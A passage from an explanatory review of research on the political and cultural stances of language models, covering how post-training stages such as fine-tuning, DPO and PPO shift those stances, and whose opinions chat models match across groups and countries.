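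With neutral wording, every model gave the same rating to at least half of its texts on 70% or more of the issues. That rating could be "neutral", so the models did not necessarily take sides that often. GPT-4o mini was consistent on 180 issues, staying neutral on 69 and leaning one way on 111. The 111 included subjects such as domestic violence, where few people would want balance, and others that divide the American public, such as gender-inclusive language.

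To compare the models with voters, the researchers subtracted the share of the models' texts against an issue from the share in favor, and did the same with votes on a website where visitors state their positions. Only 20 issues appeared in both sources. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them, but on ten issues they were more extreme than either party's voters. The website's visitors are volunteers, so they may not represent either party well.

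But a neutral request is hard to write. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared fill-in-the-blank prompts like those of *IssueBench* with more natural ones that another model wrote from real examples. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-5.4 mini's answers to neutral prompts were on average 0.48 from the midpoint with templates and 0.07 with natural prompts. Most of the difference came from prompts about climate change and the war in Ukraine, where the templates contained phrases such as "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" that the model seemed to treat as taking a side. This shows that a template can add a lean that a reader would attribute to the model, but Chalkidis wrote these phrases himself, so the *IssueBench* figures may not be inflated by the same amount.

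The same problem may affect *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study of the 2026 Swedish election co-authored by Röttger. The researchers combined 77 of the *IssueBench* templates with 107 Swedish policy proposals and gave the resulting prompts to six current models. With neutral prompts, most of ChatGPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the proposals, while most of Grok's were entirely favorable on 50. No model mostly opposed any proposal. But the researchers' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which most people would read as a request for arguments in favor. Grok may therefore have been following instructions more literally than ChatGPT in some of these cases.

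Pairs of opposing proposals help test whether a model tends to support whatever the prompt proposes. Grok's texts leaned against adding a third legal gender and strongly favored repealing the Gender Recognition Act, while the other models' texts on average favored both. Such a tendency could explain the other models' pattern but not Grok's.

Bruinsma and colleagues also measured each model's distance from Sweden's eight parties. The Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The measure has a flaw similar to the one Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. The parties' positions are coded as −2, −1, 1 or 2, with no zero. A balanced text scores 0, which is 1 away from a party that mildly agrees or disagrees and 2 away from one that does so strongly. A model that always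 wrote balanced texts would therefore appear closest to the party with the mildest answers, regardless of which side that party took.

### Comparing a base model with a chat model

To measure how post-training changes a model's opinions, researchers also have to survey the base model. Instead of answering a survey question, a base model may follow it with another question or a page of instructions to interviewers. Researchers therefore put the question in a document where an answer would come next, such as a multiple-choice test or an interview transcript. The choice of document can change the result, because a base model has no single stance on a subject.

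A sound comparison uses a base model and a chat model made from it, so that size and pre-training text are the same. The questions, option orders and method of obtaining the distribution should also be the same. If one model's distribution comes from letter probabilities and the other's from written answers, the method alone could explain the difference between them. The sampling temperature, which controls how often less likely tokens appear, also has to match because it changes the spread of answers.

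Researchers need to take care with unusable answers, such as irrelevant text from base models and refusals from chat models. If a chat model declines half the questions and researchers drop those from its results, they are comparing it with the base model on a different set of questions, and the missing ones are probably the most contentious.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) come close to this standard in *Narrowing the Horizon*, a study of the climate solutions that models propose. They gave base and post-trained models from eight families the same 64 prompts and sampled 50 answers to each at the same temperature. They compared only the relevant terms extracted from each answer, because a base model's stray text would otherwise count as diversity. Their statistical analysis separated the effect of post-training from differences between model families and between prompts.

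Peter and colleagues gave both kinds of model identical prompts, but these were instructions, which suit a chat model better than a base model. Grief-Albert and colleagues instead matched the format to the model, giving base models an interview transcript and chat models an instruction to play a survey participant. They also raised the chat models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. The base models still came closer to the public, so the higher temperature is unlikely to explain that result, but the different prompts might. Running both designs would show whether a difference between the models persists when the prompt format changes. Comparing each model with an even split among the answer options, as Grief-Albert and colleagues did, would show whether either does better than chance.

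## Which stage of post-training changes a model's stances

Comparing a base model with the finished chat model can show that post-training changed a stance, but not which stage changed it. To find that out, researchers have to question the versions in between. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained four base models (two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, from 3 to 8 billion parameters), saved copies of each during training, and asked every copy the same questions. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's stances and that preference optimization, on the datasets developers commonly use, barely changes them. Their figures support the first claim better than the second.

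### Measuring a stance as it changes

The questions came from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chat models. Bhatia and colleagues dropped the purely factual ones, such as a question about the current immigration rate, and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate action, the death penalty and religion.

Each saved copy wrote five answers to every question, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or be neutral. GPT-4o judged the stance on the topic, so answering no to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as support for immigration. Neutral answers include refusals and balanced discussions. Averaging the estimates gives the shares of supportive, neutral and opposed answers on each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%, and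 a second judge model gave the same label as GPT-4o on 93% of 25,000 answers.

The researchers then calculated two figures for each stance and each stage of training:

drift magnitude = share of answers taking the stance at the end of the stage − share at the start

drift time = training steps until the share comes close to its highest or lowest value ÷ all training steps in the stage

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of that extreme value. If neutral answers rise from 40% to a peak of 70%, the drift magnitude is 0.30. If they get there after 200 of 1,000 steps, the drift time is 0.2. The three shares add up to 1, so when one stance's share rises, the combined share of the other two falls by the same amount.

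### What fine-tuning does

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on two public datasets separately. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains about 52,000 tasks with answers, mostly generated by an older OpenAI model. Developers use both to teach models to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach political views.

On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training lasted about 6,000 steps and the researchers saved a copy every 500, so the shift was nearly complete by about the first saved copy and may have happened even faster. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and raised support for immigration by 0.15. Both versions started from the same base model, so the fine-tuning data must have caused the difference.

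The models' stances also match those in their training data. Among examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Alpaca's examples tended to be supportive whatever the topic, which may be due more to a general tendency of machine-written answers to agree than to a political lean.

WildChat's neutrality comes mostly from refusals. The researchers looked at 500 of its neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. Anyone who fine-tunes on WildChat to teach a model to follow instructions therefore also trains it to abstain as GPT-3.5 did, probably without meaning to. Abstention thus passes from one company's product to another's model through the data, even if the second company has no policy of abstaining.

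Part of the change during fine-tuning may come from the base model learning to answer questions at all, rather than from a change in values. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares the one-word answers of 105 models, raises this possibility about a similar result. In Olmo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning raised the share of answers that matched the most common answer among all the models from 23% to 54%, and later stages changed little. The base model already ranked those common answers high, so fine-tuning mostly made the model give already likely answers more often.

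### Preference optimization on ordinary data

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two public datasets of answer pairs with one answer marked as preferred. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO, and reported "minimal to no value drift".

"Minimal change" is too strong a description of some of the results on UltraFeedback. On climate action, SimPO raised the share of supportive answers by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 0.18, slightly more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had. The neutral share fell for all three methods on all three topics, by 0.05 to 0.24. These changes are mostly smaller than the 0.38 from WildChat, but a user would probably notice if one answer in four on climate policy went from neutral to supportive. The paper also cites low drift times as evidence of minimal change, but a low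 drift time only means that a change came early, and the large shift from WildChat had the lowest drift time of all.

Their explanation for the smaller effect is that the two answers in a pair usually express nearly the same values. They measured this gap by having GPT-4o estimate the stance of each answer and calculating:

gap in values = √(sum over the three stances of (preferred answer's probability − rejected answer's probability)²)

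The gap is 0 if both answers have the same stance and about 1.41 if one clearly supports the topic and the other clearly opposes it. For most pairs in both datasets, the gap was very small. The answers differed in length, tone and style instead, which fits Lambert's description of this stage. A rater comparing two replies about abortion is usually choosing between replies that take the same position.

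Although the gap is small in most pairs, the rest could still have had an effect, and the consistent fall in neutral answers suggests that they did. UltraFeedback scores answers partly on helpfulness and on following instructions. A refusal would tend to score badly on both, so training on these scores could make a model abstain less often even if no rater favored either side.

### When the preferred answer takes the other side

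To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large gap. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had a Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting the topic and one opposing it. They trained some models with the supportive answers marked as preferred and others with the opposing answers. The table shows how much this changed the share of answers on the preferred side for the smallest Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat.

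| Topic | Preferred side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

The same data therefore had very different effects depending on the method. DPO changed stances dramatically, SimPO strengthened support but could hardly create opposition, and PPO did little. The researchers trace these differences to what each method optimizes. PPO samples answers from the model, scores them with a reward model trained on the pairs, and maximizes:

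average reward − β × divergence from the fine-tuned model

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from where fine-tuning left it, and lowering β did allow larger drifts. DPO and SimPO instead raise the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's:

DPO score = β × log(answer's probability now ÷ its probability under the fine-tuned model)

SimPO score = β × average log-probability of the answer's tokens

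SimPO also sets a target margin between the two scores, and training changes the model less once it reaches that margin. Bhatia and colleagues think this is why SimPO changed stances less than DPO did.

Another possible reason is the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. It was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. The researchers used recommended settings for each method, so the comparison may reflect ordinary practice, but it can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the learning rate.

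Two of the paper's other conclusions look weaker in its full results. One is that DPO strengthens stances the model already has and moves it only partway toward others. This describes immigration reasonably well. But on abortion, opposition rose by 0.90, so at least nine in ten answers must have expressed opposition by the end. On climate action, support fell by 0.40 and opposition rose by 0.57, making opposition the majority stance. DPO raised opposition more than support on six of the 11 topics, although support may have had less room to rise.

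The other conclusion, that PPO largely preserves what fine-tuning taught, holds for models fine-tuned on WildChat. But in models fine-tuned on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition by 0.54 on economic and social policy and by 0.37 on immigration. The paper prints identical magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen versions, probably because of a copying error, so it isn't clear which model these figures belong to. WildChat and Alpaca models may differ because PPO can reward only answers that the model itself produces. A model that mostly refuses rarely produces an opposed answer to reward, while one that usually takes sides produces more of them.

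Other experiments also suggest that the content of the preference data matters more than the stage. When Liu and colleagues trained models on mixtures of two groups' answers, they isolated the effect of the last stage by using an even mixture in every earlier stage. Most models entered the last stage favoring neither group, so the lean they ended with, including after DPO, came mainly from that stage's data.

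*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) finds something similar in models released for general use. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, a tendency to favor harmless options stayed flat through fine-tuning and jumped at the DPO stage. The tendency never appeared in Olmo 3 32B Think, which went through the same stages. The Instruct model's preference data compared chat replies, while the Think model's compared strong and weak reasoning.

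### Different directions in different model families

If the data determine the result, post-training should not push every company's models the same way. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, tested this with everyday dilemmas in which a model must choose between following a local custom and allowing a personal preference that conflicts with it. For example, a guest at a dinner in India can either wait for the host to begin eating or start while the food is hot.

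Post-training made Llama 3.1 much more willing to allow the preference and Qwen 3 slightly more willing. It moved DeepSeek's model toward the custom and moved Mistral's the furthest. After post-training, Mistral's model chose the custom more than 99% of the time, although the researchers consider either choice reasonable in many of the dilemmas.

Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' published descriptions of the models. Meta says it trained Llama on human feedback for helpfulness and safety, which could lead a model to treat a person's stated wish as a goal to serve. Mistral describes its model mainly as a demonstration that the base model is easy to fine-tune. But these descriptions leave out most of the training data, so the link is only a correlation, and it doesn't explain why Mistral's model moved toward custom instead of staying where it was. The dilemmas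 are also about etiquette, so a model family that moves toward custom in them won't necessarily become more conservative on taxes or abortion.

### Whether the lean is already in the base model

Researchers disagree about whether political leans exist before post-training. Ceron and colleagues, who compared models with their training text, found that the Olmo 3 base model already took the same side as its later versions on policy issues. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven base models with their chat versions and concluded that bias toward particular countries comes from post-training. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) placed base models near the political center and their post-trained versions further left in all three of the older open model families it tested.

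Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different properties of a stance. Its direction is the side the model takes on average. Its strength is how far that average lies from the midpoint. Its consistency is how little the answer changes when the question is reworded.

Suppose a base model supports a wealth tax in 55% of its answers and opposes it in 45%, while the chat model made from it supports the tax in 95% and opposes it in 5%. On a scale from −1 to 1, the stance has gone from 0.10 to 0.90, which is the same direction but nine times the strength. If this happened on every issue, a researcher who relied on correlation, which ignores strength, would say that the base model already had the lean, but one who tested 50 of the base model's answers for a departure from neutrality would probably find none.

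In Olmo 3, pre-training may have supplied the direction of the model's stances and post-training much of their strength. The stances pointed the same way at every stage, but the base model's were weak. On two of the eight policy issues, they were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The fine-tuning data contained significantly stronger stances than the pre-training text on five of the eight issues, and the preference data did on three. But this is only one model family, and a base model that follows instructions poorly will show weak stances on any such test.

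An average near zero can also hide inconsistency. Faulborn and colleagues presented each of 89 political statements in 30 ways, combining ten introductory phrases with three versions of the statement. One Llama base model was moderately left-wing when they asked it to give its opinion and strongly right-wing when they asked it to respond. The post-trained versions leaned left with nearly any phrasing. The base model's differences canceled out in the average, so calling it neutral would be misleading.

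Bladon and Bent's finding that base models are neutral is open to a similar doubt. They described conflicts between pairs of countries, asked which country had acted more justifiably, and compared the probabilities of the answer letters A and B. They averaged over both orders of the countries, but a base model that mainly favors one letter will look neutral after this averaging, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed with survey questions. Bladon and Bent accept that post-training might create a bias or might only make an existing one visible to their test. Their "near-neutral" range is also wide enough to include odds of about two to one against China.

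Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, measured consistency directly at each stage of Olmo 3 7B's training. They asked the model to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, 30 times in the same words and then in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias deep if the model's most common answer stayed the most common in the new situations, and shallow if it didn't.

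| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Deep biases | Shallow biases |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% of questions | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Pre-training accounted for most of the deep biases, and post-training mainly added answers that depended on the wording. If political stances behave the same way, many of the leans that researchers find by asking a chat model a question in only one wording will come from post-training and disappear when they reword the question. However, this result is about butterflies rather than politics, and the post-trained models in Faulborn's study were less sensitive to phrasing than their base models.

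Post-training can also give a model a preference it did not have before. In Bladon and Bent's clearest case, Qwen 2.5, the base model was statistically indistinguishable from neutral on China, while the chat model favored it by odds of about 18 to 1. The chat model's result shows that the test can detect at least some preferences. The odds fell to about 2 to 1 when the chat model explained its reasoning before answering, so the strength of the preference depends heavily on the format.

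*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports smaller reversals. It avoids part of the format problem by including other survey questions and answers in the prompt, which gives a base model a pattern to continue. Post-training had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the direction of the model's lean on a few, including one about stay-at-home parenting in two sizes of Llama 3.1.

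### Separating the two sources

Comparing a base model with its chat version measures the total effect of post-training. Testing each stage of a released model narrows down when a change happened, but each stage has its own data, so the timing can't show whether the method or the data caused it. Bhatia and colleagues could make causal claims about fine-tuning because they fine-tuned the same base model on different data, but they didn't study what pre-training contributes. Waight and colleagues did study pre-training. They added state-scripted news to a model's pre-training data, and its answers changed.

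To compare the influence of pre-training and fine-tuning, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the fine-tuning data of two pre-trained models, Olmo and T5. Models with the same pre-training generally had more similar cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgment, than models with the same fine-tuning data. These biases may be harder to change than a stance on immigration. Repeating the swap with political questions would be a much better test of where political leans come from than another comparison of base and chat models.

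Pre-training can also influence a model's values through the reward model in PPO, which developers usually build from a base model too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, Google's open model family. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data. A developer could therefore collect balanced ratings and still reward one set of values over another because of the text the reward model was pre-trained on.

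## Which groups and countries chat models agree with most

When nobody tells a chat model whose views to represent, its survey answers tend to be closer to those of liberal Americans than conservative ones, and closer to those of Americans than of most other nationalities. Both patterns hold in fairly recent models. It is less certain that post-training causes them, because most of the evidence comes from obsolete models.

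### Groups within the United States

Santurkar and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew Research Center polls. They put the questions to four base models and five post-trained models from OpenAI and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, and compared the answers with those of the American public and 60 groups within it. The table gives the alignment scores (1 is a perfect match) of davinci, an OpenAI base model, and two of OpenAI's post-trained models.

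| Group | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.708 |

All four base models were closest to moderates and people on low incomes. Text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals and people on high incomes, and OpenAI's post-trained models in general matched educated people best. But text-davinci-003 was further from every group than davinci was. Its score was 0.053 lower with liberals, the smallest drop, and 0.111 lower with very conservative people. One reason is that it usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while opinions within every group are more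 divided.

The table also makes the effect of post-training look larger than it was. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model than davinci, so some of the difference between the two may come from pre-training. Text-davinci-001, an earlier model more closely related to davinci, matched moderates and liberals about equally and was still slightly closer to poor people than to rich people. AI21's post-trained model also stayed closest to moderates and people on low incomes.

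Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups OpenAI's models matched best resemble the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Those raters were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated. This plausibly explains the liberal lean, but OpenAI hasn't published who rated answers for its commercial models.

The raters' demographics are a weaker explanation for the groups that all nine models matched poorly, which included people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Almost none of the InstructGPT raters were over 65, but the base models had no raters and also matched older people poorly. Near-random answering, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues linked to the low scores of older and widowed people, is a better explanation here.

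The lean also depended on the topic. On religion, text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best. For a given trait, such as income, education or ideology, the group it matched best overall was also its best match on an average of only 57.5% of topics.

The political part of the result also holds for GPT-4.1, a much later model. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that it scored 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans on nearly the same questions. Those scores are within text-davinci-003's range for liberals and conservatives, so GPT-4.1 was about as far from both sides as the earlier model.

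*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-played conversations and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged −7.8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This suggests that chat models do not inevitably lean liberal, although Grok's scores varied far more between scenarios than most other models' did.

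Evidence on age and income is thinner. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked eleven chat models what share of people would agree with each of 400 moral rules of thumb, and compared the answers with those of American crowdworkers. All eleven were closest to people who were under 40, had never married and had no children. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, but three, including GPT-4o, were closest to those earning under $30,000. There were only 100 crowdworkers, so some of these groups must have been very small. The crowdworkers were also guessing what others think rather than giving their own views. The result on age fits the earlier finding about people over 65, but the income result is too mixed to support the claim that chat models agree more with the wealthy.

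### Countries

Durmus and colleagues applied the same approach across countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They gave the questions to Anthropic's model in three ways: as written, preceded by a question asking how someone from a named country would respond, and translated into Russian, Chinese or Turkish.

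With the questions as written, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions made little difference. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to American and Canadian opinion than to Russian opinion.

Naming a country had a larger effect, making the answers most similar to that country's. But the answers could be caricatures. For example, about 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, and 42.1% called it acceptable. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model assigned 73.9% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable", with the explanation that Russians hold traditional family values and follow Orthodox morality.

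The same question shows that a model's answers can be closer to Americans' answers than to any other group's and still differ widely from them. About 31% of Americans said that premarital sex is unacceptable, but by default the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8%.

### Whether post-training makes models more American

Durmus and colleagues report in a footnote that they also varied how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the model received. Earlier work had found that the amount of RLHF could change a model's political preferences considerably. To their surprise, it had no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled.

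In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) seem to have found the opposite. They tested two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and four chat models made from them. They used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that pollsters had asked in all seven of their chosen countries: the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They calculated how much more similar each model was to Americans than to people in each of the other countries. The table shows this American lead, in percentage points, for Llama 2 and Meta's chat model based on it.

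| Compared with | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Both base models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, while all the chat models agreed more with Americans. The United States' lead over Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Durmus and colleagues compared larger and smaller amounts of RLHF, while Ryan and colleagues compared a base model with a finished assistant. If supervised fine-tuning or the earliest RLHF caused most of the change in a model's opinions, adding more RLHF would change little. This is plausible because Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning largely sets a model's stances. Ryan and colleagues could not check this explanation for Llama 2 Chat because Meta had not released the version between fine-tuning and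 RLHF.

Liu and colleagues also recently showed that preference training can leave an existing lean in place. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama 3.1 on opinions ranging from purely Republican to almost purely Democratic, then trained each copy further on an even mixture of the two. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every copy close to the middle, but DPO left each one near where it had started. Anthropic used RLHF rather than DPO, so this is only an analogy. But if Anthropic's raters were divided on most questions, more of their feedback might not have moved the model much either.

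Durmus and colleagues might not have called a change of two to six points strong, even though it is enough to put the United States ahead of Nigeria. Their country averages were also less comparable, because pollsters had asked most of the 2,556 questions in only a few countries. Anthropic's principles in favor of non-American perspectives could also have offset a drift toward American opinion.

Near-random answers may also partly explain the Nigerian result. If Nigerians were more divided than Americans on these 245 questions, Llama 2's answers would have resembled theirs even if it had learned nothing about Nigeria. Any training that made the model respond to the content of the questions would then have ended the resemblance.

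If the shift is real, American raters cannot fully explain it. Only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences. The other three chat models learned from GPT-4's ratings, and they also moved toward American opinion. The shift could have come from GPT-4 or from the example answers used in fine-tuning.

Ryan and colleagues tested one possible route, the reward model that scored answers during the training of a chat model called Starling. They gave it 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had it score answers naming different countries. Its ranking of countries correlated at 0.93 with how favorably Americans rated them in a 2017 Gallup poll. But Starling's ranking barely resembled the reward model's and closely matched those of the other models built on Mistral 7B. A reward model therefore doesn't always pass its bias on to the chat model. In this case, the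 training prompts probably included few questions of this kind, so the reward model's ranking of countries had little chance to influence Starling's.

### Newer models, and whether they favor their developer's country

Later chat models still tend to agree most with people in the United States and similar countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* compares eight models with people in 66 countries and regions, on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. The researchers asked each model what percentage of people would choose each answer, without naming a population. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had its highest alignment score with the United States (0.897), followed closely by Chile, and its lowest with Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). Its score with China was 0.817, lower than the 0.835 for GPT-5, an American model.

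A country with fairly typical opinions will score well with any model that gives middling answers, so some of the high scores are weak evidence about the model itself. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia were all near the top for DeepSeek-R1, but average world opinion matched them even better than the model did. Compared with that average, DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to the United States, closer to some other developed countries and further from most other countries, especially developing ones such as Libya, Egypt and Myanmar.

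*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether models favor their developer's country. The researchers gave ten Chinese and ten American chat models a 36-item questionnaire on moral values and 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. They compared the pattern of each model's ratings with the ratings of several thousand Chinese and American respondents.

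Both Chinese and American models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was on average 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the developer's country made no significant difference.

The moral questionnaire is a weaker test than the survey. Even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, so a lean toward Americans on the questionnaire comes partly from the measure itself. But the models leaned toward Americans much more than the average Chinese answers did, and the survey questions did not have this problem.

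A few subjects account for much of the gap. On the moral questionnaire, the gap came from items about caring for others, which Americans and the models rated far higher than Chinese respondents did. Haslett and colleagues suggest that training assistants to be harmless may raise the models' ratings on these items. On the survey, the models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and rated corporal punishment and claiming government benefits without being entitled to them as less justifiable. Chinese models on average rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

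Two other studies also find no sign that models favor the views of their home country or region, but neither adds much evidence. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) found no statistically significant link between a developer's region and a model's position on American political questions. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, found that none of three models from the United States, Poland and China matched its home country best. But they used only one question, on the importance of God, had the models play people of a given age, sex and education, and substituted Slovaks for Poles because the survey had no recent Polish data.

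The developer's country does seem to matter when the question is about particular politicians or states. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared how models described prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgments differed between models from different regions, and also between languages for the same model. Bladon and Bent similarly found that Qwen 2.5, a Chinese chat model, strongly favored China in disputes with other countries. A Chinese model can therefore share American attitudes to divorce and still favor China over another state. China's government requires models to uphold "core socialist values", and developers probably have more reason to apply that rule to questions about the state than to questions about casual sex.

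Chinese developers probably gave their models American attitudes unintentionally. Haslett and colleagues suggest two likely sources: the large share of web text that is in English, and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on output from OpenAI's models. Liu and colleagues trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families on output from a Llama model with a known lean. The small models picked up the lean even though the training text contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer that means to copy only another model's skills may therefore copy its values too, which would be an accidental override.

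### The language of the question

Researchers disagree about whether asking in a country's language brings a model's answers closer to those of its people. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages. Changing the language shifted the answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but hardly any of this shift was toward the answers of that language's speakers. Only Gemini came closer to them on average, by 0.012, and Qwen moved away by 0.034. This agrees with a 2023 finding by Durmus and colleagues.

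*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports clearer gains. Asking in Chinese raised DeepSeek-R1's score with China from 0.817 to 0.850 and GPT-5's from 0.835 to 0.860. The results may differ because Wedgwood and colleagues asked models for their own answer, while this study asked for percentages. A request in Chinese for percentages may lead the model to estimate Chinese opinion rather than give its own. A user in Shanghai who asks for an opinion is in the situation that Wedgwood and colleagues tested, and would probably get much the same answer as a user in Chicago.

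None of these studies can place a single model precisely. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to locate twelve models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by their answers to ten survey questions. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four Chinese models, all landed in the half of the map that stands for self-expression rather than survival, where Western countries cluster. But making the prompt friendlier or more combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. In 42% of model-question pairs, random variation and rewording together outweighed the differences between models. The evidence for a general Western lean is therefore strong, but it doesn't support finer claims, such as that one model is more Swedish and another more Canadian.

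### Recent pairs of base and chat models

Few researchers have compared recent chat models with their base models to find out where a liberal or American lean came from.

Recent pairs of base and chat models do not show the political shift that Santurkar and colleagues reported. *PoliticsBench* gave a Qwen base model a score of 25.7 and its instruction-tuned version 26.1, nearly the same liberal lean. The Olmo 3 base model that Ceron and colleagues tested already leaned the same way as its chat version, though less strongly. Faulborn and colleagues did find a leftward shift, but in older model families. The evidence that post-training turns a moderate model into a liberal one therefore comes mostly from older models, and the evidence that it favors the views of richer and better-educated people comes from OpenAI's early models.

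One possible reason for the change is that newer pre-training text contains more chatbot output and more web pages that developers chose because they resemble such output. A recent base model may have picked up some of an assistant's opinions before its own post-training began.

The evidence that post-training increases agreement with Americans still comes from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both released in 2023. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested a larger and newer model, Llama 3.1 70B, at every stage of its conversion into Tülu 3, using survey answers from 12 countries. But each version was told whom to imitate, so the results don't show whose opinions it gives by default. Post-training also may not shift all newer model families the same way. In the dilemmas of Borah and colleagues, it pushed only some families toward putting individual preference above local custom, a choice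 usually considered more American.

Anyone could repeat Ryan and colleagues' comparison on a recent open model if its developer has released the base version. Only OpenAI could repeat it on GPT-5.4, and only Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.6, because neither company has released its base model.

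## Why post-trained models give a narrower range of opinions than people do

A chat model that leans toward no group can still misrepresent a public by giving one answer where people give several. This happens partly because the standard objective in preference optimization can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model, even if the raters are a perfect sample of the public. But preference optimization is only one stage of post-training, and supervised fine-tuning often removes more of the spread.

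### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

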